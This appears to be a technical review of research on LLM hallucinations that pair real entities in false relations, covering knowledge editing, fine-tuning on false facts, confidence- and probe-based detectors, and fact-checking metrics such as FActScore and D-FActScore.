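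On prompts that mostly asked the models to continue a sentence about a real person or thing, about 37 of 50 proposed differences between the original and edited models passed. According to one that passed, the original model described entertainers as entertainers, with small factual errors, while the edited model often described them as political figures with ties to the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the answers inserted by the edits was Tirana, the capital of Albania. A false connection between a real singer and Albania is a recombination, and the inserted facts are its most likely source.

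The edited model also changed in ways with no obvious link to the inserted objects. It was more likely to turn a conversation into a questionnaire and to justify harm or deception. The questionnaire style may come from the format of the edits, which Pope and colleagues took from a set of questions. The ten edits therefore produced both recombinations and broader damage, but we can't tell which was more common because the method describes themes and doesn't count individual false claims.

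### The original fact is still there

A model edited to give a new answer may still hold the old one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* with edits such as changing a model's answer from "radium" to "krypton" when it is asked what Marie Curie discovered. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

They trained a single *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which weights in the edited matrix to keep (one) and which to remove (zero). They trained it to make many different edited models prefer their original answers again, while removing few weights and otherwise changing the models' behaviour as little as possible.

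The resulting masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. On edits that weren't used in training, the original answer was more likely than the inserted one in 68% to 82% of cases with a mask, and in at most 7.2% without one. The same mask worked for so many facts that it can't have contained them, so the model must have kept them. The test edits covered the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits, so a mask might do worse on others.

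Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edit changes the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added about 35 times as much support for the inserted answer as it had given the original answer before the edit. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, and the average probability of the model's answer rose from 4.5% for the original facts to 87% for the inserted ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edited layer added modest support, but attention in layers 19 to 21 amplified it. The researchers call this *over-attention*. The masks removed it, and leaving a mask in place while ROME made new edits cut their success rate from 98% to 38%.

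Over-attention would fit the interference in the Messi example. If later layers pick up a very strong "Germany" signal from his name, they may do so even when the question is about his mother. Holmov and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite earlier research that linked excessive attention to an edited entity with damage to other facts.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) agrees with Holmov and colleagues about the role of attention but attributes more of the change to the MLPs. It measured how much each layer raised or lowered the probabilities of the old and new answers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. Holmov and colleagues found that the MLPs after the edited layer behaved much as they had before the edit. Both findings could be partly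 right, because an MLP can lower an answer's score without erasing the fact behind it.

In either case, an edited model is a bit like one in which a common fact overshadows a rarer one, because it has the right fact but a stronger signal determines its output. But ROME creates that signal artificially, and these experiments don't show that ordinary training produces one of similar strength.

### When the change doesn't spread

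When one fact in a model is edited, some related facts should change too. Suppose a developer updates a model after an election so that it names the new president. If someone then asks who the president's wife is, the model may still name the former president's wife. That answer used to be true, but it now recombines an old fact with a new one by pairing the new president with the former president's wife, both of whom are real people. The answer doesn't contain the new president's name, so a search for that name would miss the error.

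The consequences of an edit for other facts are known as *ripple effects*, a term from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, checks six things. For the edit about Messi's citizenship, or a similar one, they would be:

- **Logical generalisation.** If an edit gives Messi a new brother, that man's brother should be Messi.
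- **Compositionality I.** The capital of the country Messi is a citizen of should be Berlin.
- **Compositionality II.** The captain of the team that won the 2022 World Cup should be a citizen of Germany, since that captain was Messi.
- **Subject aliasing.** The edit should also work for "Leo Messi".
- **Preservation.** If an edit gives Messi another brother, his existing brothers should remain.
- **Relation specificity.** Messi's birthplace and parents should stay the same.

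The two kinds of compositionality are two-hop questions in which the edited fact is either the first step or the second. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for such questions, found that most editing methods could make GPT-J recall real updates almost perfectly, but the edited model's accuracy on multi-step questions fell well below the unedited model's. Accuracy fell further with many edits at once. Having the model write out the steps helped a lot, as it does with facts from ordinary training.

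Cao and colleagues give separate scores for the two positions. The table shows how ROME did on 120 edits from RippleEdits, in per cent.

| Test | GPT2-XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96 | 99 |
| Another name for the subject | 53 | 73 |
| Edited fact as the first step | 22 | 20 |
| Edited fact as the second step | 0 | 4 |
| Other facts about the subject | 27 | 53 |

The small transformer in the earlier two-hop experiment had the same weakness with isolated facts, because it stored them in layers that it used too early. ROME's design seems likely to cause the same problem. It edits layer 17 of 48 in GPT2-XL and layer 5 of 32 in Llama 2, where the subject's name appears. A question about the 2022 captain doesn't contain Messi's name, and by the time the model has identified him, it may have passed the edited layer. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and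 their results lack an unedited baseline, so these old models may be bad at such questions even without edits.

Holmov and colleagues suggest instead that an edit may only suppress the original fact when the model answers a direct question, so the old fact could still influence answers the model reaches indirectly. This is plausible, but they didn't test edited models on related facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) looked at a third possibility, that an edit spreads to another fact when learning either fact would change the model's weights in similar ways. Two facts can be similar in this sense without one following from the other, so edits would spread rather haphazardly.

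### Editing methods in 2026

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts around each edit into those that should change and those that should stay the same, and measured failures in both groups. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should change took the right new value, while 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same went from right to wrong. With GLAME, the best method on both measures, 54.5% of the facts that should stay the same still went from right to wrong.

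Even these figures may overstate how well the methods work. In the paper's main tests, the researchers gave every method a list of related facts to change along with the main one, so a correct new value doesn't show that the change spread by itself. On the other hand, they made hundreds of edits in successive batches, and some of the damage may have built up over time.

Their own method plans the whole group of changes together and rejects an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work, which happened for about 4% of edits. In Llama 3 8B, it raised relation specificity to 72.4%, compared with 58.7% for the best competing method and 36.1% for ROME. It needs a list of the facts that should and shouldn't change, which is hard to draw up for all the facts stored in a model.

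In these tests, relation specificity means something different. Huang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a failure, whereas Liu and colleagues scored whether the inserted object leaked into other facts. If the edited model names the wrong city as Messi's birthplace, it fails Huang and colleagues' test whether the city is in Germany or Peru. Their results therefore show how often the edited model gets other facts wrong, but not how many of those errors are recombinations with the inserted object.

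Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because RippleEdits scores an edit's effects only if the edit itself worked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points this out and reports that, in its own tests, the number of edits each score was based on ranged from 18 to 99. Two methods could therefore be scored on quite different facts.

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and keep new facts in an external memory, from which the model retrieves them when it answers. This can work for closed models too, but the model still has to combine the retrieved facts with those stored in its weights. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as where two films were both shot, after changing the locations of one of them. MeLLo, a memory-based method, scored 39.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 3.8% with Qwen2.5-3B.

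### Teaching a model one false fact

Developers update models more often by fine-tuning than by editing a single matrix. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of fine-tuning in four recent open models: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

They first built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept those they could verify in Wikidata. They left out relations with several equally good answers, such as a person's children, so that a changed answer would normally be an error. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, and the distance between two facts is the number of steps from neighbour to neighbour that it takes to connect them.

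For each test, they fine-tuned a model on a false fact, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. The training set had 150 questions about this fact and 500 ordinary questions meant to protect the model's other knowledge. They then asked about facts one to five steps away that the model had previously answered correctly. The *flip rate* is the share of these answers that became wrong:

flip rate at distance *d* = answers that became wrong / answers that were right before

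Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and another fact, 36% of answers flipped. The rate was 38% for the smallest model, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma. In a separate experiment with 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were much higher and declined only slowly with distance:

| Distance from the false fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flipped (%) | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 |

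Zhang and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from fact to fact, but general damage to the model is an obvious alternative explanation when three-quarters of answers flip five steps away. The researchers included 50 unrelated questions to check for such damage but don't report the scores. Another of their experiments makes general damage more likely. After they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 100 false facts from a public benchmark, 89.9% of its correct answers flipped on questions that shared no entity with any of those facts.

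The flip rate also doesn't show what the new answers were. If the model says that Lyon is the capital of Italy, the answer is a recombination that uses the inserted object. If it says Milan, the answer is a recombination without that object, or perhaps just a guess. Some flips may not be false claims, because the scoring required an exact match with an accepted name and would reject a correct answer inside a longer sentence. FACTPROP is good evidence that fine-tuning on a false fact can cause many errors, but it doesn't show how many are recombinations.

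### Similar names and popular answers

One kind of recombination, the merging of two similarly named things, is easier to look for. For example, an update about Apple Inc. might damage a fact about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company. The researchers scored each pair of names for similarity, based on how many letters must change to turn one name into the other.

| Similarity of names | Share of pairs (%) | Answers that flipped (%) |
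|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8 | 63.5 |

Nearly identical names carried a much higher risk of flipping, but were so rare that they accounted for only about 1.4% of all flips. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, name similarity had almost no correlation with flipping. Confusion between similarly spelled names therefore explains few of these errors. The measure covers only spelling, so it would miss confusion between two French cities or two physicists with different names.

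A fact's popularity mattered more. The researchers called a fact popular if many other facts in the network have the same answer, such as "United States". In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. This is surprising because common answers usually displace rare ones when facts compete. But popular facts may also tend to involve particular relations, such as the country a city is in, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate the two influences.

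They also conclude that false facts about popular answers do more damage to other answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, yet one comparison in the detailed results for that model shows the opposite. Without any protection, updates to rare facts flipped 85.1% of answers on average, compared with 80.5% for updates to popular facts, though each group had only ten updates.

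The proposed remedy is to add a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the model's predictions change on a small set of popular facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen facts reduced it to 74.7%. The results on public benchmarks were less consistent. In one test on Gemma, protecting popular facts lowered the flip rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, but protecting random facts raised it to 35.1%. A penalty for changing correct answers shouldn't cause more of them to change, so the damage probably depends a good deal on the details of the fine-tuning as well as on which facts are popular.

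## Can a model's own signals give a recombination away?

The editing experiments showed that a model's confidence can be higher for a false claim than for a true one. This is a problem for detectors that use only the model itself, because most of them look for signs of low confidence. These detectors are still attractive because they don't need a search engine or a reference work, and some can run while the model is generating text.

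### Agreement between repeated answers

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times. Models choose each token partly at random, so a model that is guessing will often change its answer. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes two well-known methods that use this idea. SelfCheckGPT measures how much the answers differ from one another. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers that have the same meaning, so that "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Honolulu is his birthplace" count as one answer, and then calculates

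H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers about somebody's birthplace might look like this:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| One city seven times, another three times | 0.61 |
| The same city ten times | 0 |

The entropy in the last row is zero whether the city is right or wrong, so a model that always answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born would pass the test.

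*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy was a weak guide to errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes on the same questions reached 0.77 to 0.92. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers chat models' answers with an average probability of at least 95%. Within this group, agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. These low scores were unsurprising because the restriction excludes most errors that vary between samples. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did somewhat better on the same answers (0.69 and 0.73), so even very confident errors can differ measurably from right answers.

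Newer models have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4.1, released in 2025, answered each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. Even when more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. In the paper's own experiments, reasoning before answering made errors more consistent. Reasoning also prevents many errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by asking again.

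### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined such errors precisely in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then drew 15 more answers at random. A wrong first answer is a *self-consistent* error if all 15 others have the same meaning as the first, and an *inconsistent* error if any of them differs.

A model can meet this definition of a self-consistent error while still giving the right answer a noticeable probability. The researchers drew the 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. When there are two possible tokens, this setting squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the answer depends on a single token, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. The wrong answer's probability rises to 0.81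 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%, so it will come up 15 times in a row 83% of the time.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. If a larger model concentrates its probability more, some errors that varied in smaller models will become self-consistent, so the trend doesn't have to mean that larger models learn more false facts.

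The researchers then tested four families of detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

- **Probability** is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
- **Self-assessment** asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True".
- **Semantic entropy** compares ten answers.
- **A probe** reads the hidden state at the last token. The researchers trained it either on the same set of questions as the test or on the other set.

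They used equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors and compared each group with correct answers. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Self-assessment | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, trained on the other questions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
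| Probe, trained on the same questions | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did worse than chance on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error, because if all 15 answers agree, the entropy is about zero. If every error and 90% of the correct answers score exactly zero, the AUROC is 0.45, since ties count as half and the remaining correct answers have higher entropy than the errors.

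The drop for probes is more informative, because a probe doesn't compare answers. But it may partly reflect how the researchers chose the errors. If a probe relies on signs of uncertainty in the hidden state, it will do worse on errors chosen for their stability, because those signs will be weaker. A fairer test would compare self-consistent errors only with equally stable correct answers. Still, an AUROC of 0.81 is well above chance, so many of these errors do differ from correct answers inside the model, as did some mix-ups between facts in a prompt.

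### Help from a second model

Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. They combined the two:

score = (1 − λ) · first model's probe + λ · second model's probe

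The weight λ was chosen on questions set aside for this purpose. On self-consistent errors, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when trained on the same questions, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when trained on the other set.

Much of the gain seems to come from the second model's knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ was 1, which ignores the smaller model's signals. Even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, used alone, reached 0.81 on these answers, compared with 0.83 for the probe on the model that had written them. So the answering model's hidden states seem to add little to what another model can detect from the answer. Strictly speaking, this remedy no longer relies on the model's own signals, but it needs only one pass through the second model and no search.

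### Are self-consistent errors recombinations?

Recombinations overlap with the errors Tan and colleagues describe, but neither category contains the other. Tan and colleagues define their errors by how often the model repeats an answer, while a recombination depends on whether its parts exist.

A recombination can be unstable. In the earlier St Basil's Cathedral example, the right and wrong answers were both fairly likely, so asking several times would probably produce both. An invention can be very stable if the model learned a nonexistent paper from a false reference in its training text. Guesses can be stable too. If a model names the same well-known city whenever it doesn't know where a basketball player was born, it will give that city each time it is asked about the same player.

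Still, recombinations that come from recall are probably more stable than guesses on average. Cheang and colleagues found that checking whether answers agreed was much less effective at detecting associated hallucinations than unassociated ones.

Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open, and suggest misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a more specific explanation. They think that a model learns a true fact from many different contexts, which makes it robust, whereas a "stubborn" error comes from memorising rare or noisy text and is easy to disturb. Their detector adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates

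S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′))

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the last layer's weights would have to change to make the answer more likely, and g′ is the gradient after adding noise. The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction a lot. In one check, a measure of the loss's curvature was 2.5 times as large for stubborn errors as for facts. The score reportedly outperformed methods based on entropy or hidden states.

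This explanation conflicts with knowledge overshadowing, in which a model gives the wrong answer because that answer is part of a very common pattern. Many true sentences in different contexts link Obama to Chicago, so by Liew and colleagues' reasoning, the wrong answer "Chicago" might be as robust as a fact. Their method could then work well on errors from noisy text but miss recombinations caused by overshadowing. Testing this would require sorting robust errors by their source in the training text, which is possible only for models whose training text is public.

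### Probes that flag names and dates in long texts

All these tests used short answers. A chatbot's biography of a scientist may contain fifty names, dates and titles, most of them correct, and a single score for the whole text wouldn't show which ones to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it.

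To get labelled examples, the researchers first had several open models write long answers about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations, searched the web for each, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

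These labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's hidden state, near the top of the model, and turns it into a probability p that the token belongs to a false detail. Its training loss has two parts:

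L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over single tokens i. The second runs over marked phrases s and uses the maximum within each phrase. The label y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy CE is −ln p if y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y is 0. The weight w is ten times as large for tokens inside a marked phrase as for other tokens.

The second part is there because a label often covers more words than the error does. Suppose a probe gives the three words of the false phrase "born in 2002" the scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The first part penalises the low scores on "born" and "in" by 2.30 each before weighting, although nothing is wrong with those words. The second part uses only the highest score and gives a penalty of 0.11. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mostly from the one that reveals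 the error.

A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's earlier layers. This can change what the model writes, so the researchers tested a penalty for such changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty kept the model's behaviour nearly the same, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of hallucinations that the LoRA probe caught when it also flagged 10% of correct items.

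| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Simple probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65 |

In a text with 40 correct details and 10 false ones, the LoRA probe would catch about seven of the false details and wrongly flag four correct ones. That would help someone decide what to check first, but the probe isn't reliable enough to correct a text automatically. The trivia result probably overstates performance, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

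When the researchers made Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high, the accuracy of its attempted answers on another set of factual questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But it attempted only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%, so the number of correct answers fell by more than half.

Asking the models whether one of their own sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well for trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68). Kim and colleagues found that a model's internal signals were more informative than its output about errors that persisted through every rephrasing.

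Probes trained on one model also detected hallucinations in other models' texts, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 below that of the writing model's own probe. The probes therefore mostly don't depend on how the writing model arrived at its answer, so a high score doesn't show whether an error came from false recall or from a guess.

### Does a real name in a false relation count?

Claude's instructions say that an entity must be correct in its context as well as real, so its labels should cover recombinations even though the probes are described as detectors of "fabricated" entities. For example, Claude should label some part of "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" as "not supported". When Claude couldn't attribute an error to a single name or date, it sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as one saying that a treaty failed because of opposition from Henry Jackson, a real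 senator.

The training data therefore includes some recombinations but probably not all of them. The same instructions tell Claude to ignore small technicalities and look for things the model has clearly made up, so Claude could miss a slightly wrong date but probably not a nonexistent book. The planted errors included wrong dates, misattributed quotations and wrong numbers, which are mostly recombinations. The 80.6% therefore gives some idea of how many recombinations the labels cover, but it doesn't measure how many the probes catch.

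Obeso and colleagues report similar probe scores across types of entity, such as dates, people and organisations, but they don't give separate scores for real entities in false relations and for invented entities. They acknowledge that errors about relations are a limitation of their approach. An AUROC of 0.90 could mean that the probe detects both kinds of error equally well, or that it detects nearly all inventions and far fewer recombinations.

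Word order also makes recombinations harder to detect than invented names, which are false as soon as they are complete. If a model writes "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry", nothing is wrong until the last word, because she did win a prize in 1903. A probe that scores "1903" as the model writes it can't take "Chemistry" into account. If the label marks the year as the error, the probe is trained on a token where the sentence could still have turned out true.

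Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same labels to train a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. At a 10% false-alarm rate, this raised the share of hallucinations caught from 17% to 69% on trivia questions, but only from 69% to 70% in long factual answers. The AUROC figures are less trustworthy because they match the reported accuracy to four decimal places in every row. The paper doesn't report results by type of error either.

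### Tests that separate the two errors

The closest recent test uses outside judges instead of the model's own signals. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, to find two kinds of factual error without web access. "Contradictions" use a wrong entity or relation and are mostly recombinations. "Fabrications" include invented entities as well as exaggerated and unverifiable claims.

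The researchers used the test set of *HAD*, in which GPT-4o had planted the errors, and FAVABench, in which people had marked errors that models made on their own. The table gives the percentage of errors that three of the judges missed. Jev and Perplexity's model are *decision models*, which return a verdict and a probability instead of text.

| Judge | *HAD*, contradictions | *HAD*, fabrications | FAVABench, contradictions | FAVABench, fabrications |
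|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 28 | 8 | 17 | 41 |
| Perplexity's model | 41 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| Jev | 42 | 5 | 38 | 25 |

On the *HAD* texts, all six judges missed more contradictions than fabrications. On FAVABench, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's model missed more fabrications than contradictions. GPT-6 Sol also wrongly flagged 48% of the correct texts there when it looked for contradictions, compared with 22% when it looked for fabrications, so its overall accuracy was about the same for both errors.

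The *HAD* result therefore can't settle whether recombinations are harder to detect. Planted inventions such as a "chromoflare device" may be unusually easy to spot, while the fabrications in FAVABench include opinions stated as facts, which are hard for anyone to classify. A fine-tuned detector did much worse on recall errors than on fabricated entities in the earlier finding, but that finding came from the same *HAD* test set, so it isn't independent support.

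A judge model's confidence helped little. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 69% of its wrong verdicts, averaged over five kinds of error.

A similar contrast appears in texts that a model writes from a source document. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports recall separately for statements that conflict with the source and for additions that have no basis in it. In answers to questions, its detection method caught 14% of the obvious conflicts and 88% of the obvious baseless additions. In summaries, it caught 17% and 50%, respectively. A conflict could be a recombination, as when a summary gives one person another's role, but it could also be a wrong number. Conflicts were much rarer than additions in these texts, which may have made them harder to learn to detect.

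### What a fair test would need

Recall on recombinations from one benchmark can't be reliably compared with recall on inventions from another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, found that hallucination detection benchmarks differ in their text sources, error types and annotation units. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators mark characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each unit.

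A fair test would compare both errors in one model's answers about the same subjects. It could ask for papers by particular researchers, because a wrong answer can be either a real paper by somebody else (a recombination) or a title that doesn't exist (an invention). For each researcher, the test would include one error of each kind and one correct answer. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar names couldn't tell these three answers apart, since the researcher's name is the same in each.

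Invented titles might still stand out by their wording, so the two groups should have titles of similar length and probability. The test should also identify likely guesses, for instance by checking whether the model credits the same paper to many other researchers. Otherwise, easily detected guesses could make recombinations from recall look easier to detect than they are. Stable and varying errors need separate scores for the same reason.

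The researchers would then set one cut-off, such as the score at which a detector flags 10% of the correct answers, and report how many recombinations and inventions the detector flags. If the true rates were 70% for recombinations and 85% for inventions, they would need about 120 errors of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The *HAD* test set has about that many errors of each type, but here the model would have to produce the errors itself, and somebody would have to confirm that each invented paper doesn't exist.

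## Do fact-checkers notice when true statements are joined falsely?

A checker that compares a text with an outside source doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch an error that the model repeats every time. Most automatic checkers, though, check long texts one small piece at a time. This helps them find false pieces, but they can pass a text that connects true pieces falsely.

### Checking a text piece by piece

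The best-known measure of this kind is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. For each statement, the checker retrieves passages from a source such as Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether they support it.
3. The score is the share of statements that have support.

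If A is the list of atomic facts in a text *y*, and C is the source, then

FS(*y*) = (1/|A|) Σ [C supports *a*]

The sum runs over the facts *a* in A, and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. If the source supports 24 of a biography's 30 facts, the biography scores 80%.

The formula works only if true pieces make a true whole, which can fail even within a single sentence. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" could split into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". Both are true, so the false sentence would score 100%. If the splitter kept the field and the year together, the score would be 0%. Methods differ a lot in how finely they split text. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite a comparison in which the average number of pieces per biography ranged from about 20 to 33.

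### Two men called Dick Hanley

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach. Wikipedia has a page on each man, and together the pages support every atomic fact, so the biography scores 100%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in 1970.

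To find out how common this is, they collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average). They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and four open models (Llama 2 in two sizes, Tulu and Vicuna). Each model received five short Wikipedia passages related to a name and had to write a biography from those passages alone, with citations. The passages came with their page titles, some of which identified the person. These mergers are therefore closer to the mix-ups between entities in a prompt than to failures of recall, and they resemble the cases where chatbots gave real people parts of someone else's life.

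The researchers' corrected measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the check. It first puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they are about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and checks the group's facts against that page only:

D-FS(*y*) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports *a*]

Here Cᵢ is the page for group *i*, and the inner sum runs over the facts in that group. In a biography of John Hemming, a historian and explorer, one model attributed to him another man's school and a third man's physics degree. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

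Three annotators rated 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show, on average, how many people a reader would think a text was about and how many people's facts it actually contained.

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

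Measured accuracy fell by about 9 points for Tulu and 16 for Llama, which dropped from second place to last. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, so its individual facts were accurate, but it nearly always presented them as one person's life. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

Chiang and Lee also ran an automatic version of the measure on all 500 names. It showed smaller drops for the open models, roughly 2 to 11 points, but it gave higher scores than the annotators did, so it probably misses some mergers. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than the smaller one. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't assume that current chatbots merge facts at the same rates, though the flaw in the measure doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

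Citation checking has the same flaw. If every sentence cites a passage that supports it, the text gets a perfect score even when the passages are about different people.

D-FActScore needs a source that is already sorted by person, which is hard to arrange for somebody who has no Wikipedia page and shares a name with others on the web. It also addresses only confusion about identity. Chiang and Lee point out that someone could write that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link is nonsense, and neither measure would detect the error.

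### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a benchmark that tests for false order, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Each of its 1,303 items pairs a long source, either a literary text or a television episode transcript, with one correct summary and four false ones.

To make a false summary, GPT-4o-mini split the correct one into events, and an algorithm shuffled them. The model then wrote the story up one event at a time, with instructions to treat each new event as happening after everything before it. The degree of shuffling is

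D = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

Five events make ten pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them, so D = 0.1. Reorderings with a small D are harder to detect because most of the story remains in order. Human reviewers checked 200 of the false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the meaning.

The table shows the AUROC of several checkers in separating correct summaries from false ones.

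| Checker | Easy (D = 0.80–0.90) | Medium (0.55–0.65) | Hard (0.30–0.40) | Extreme (0.05–0.15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
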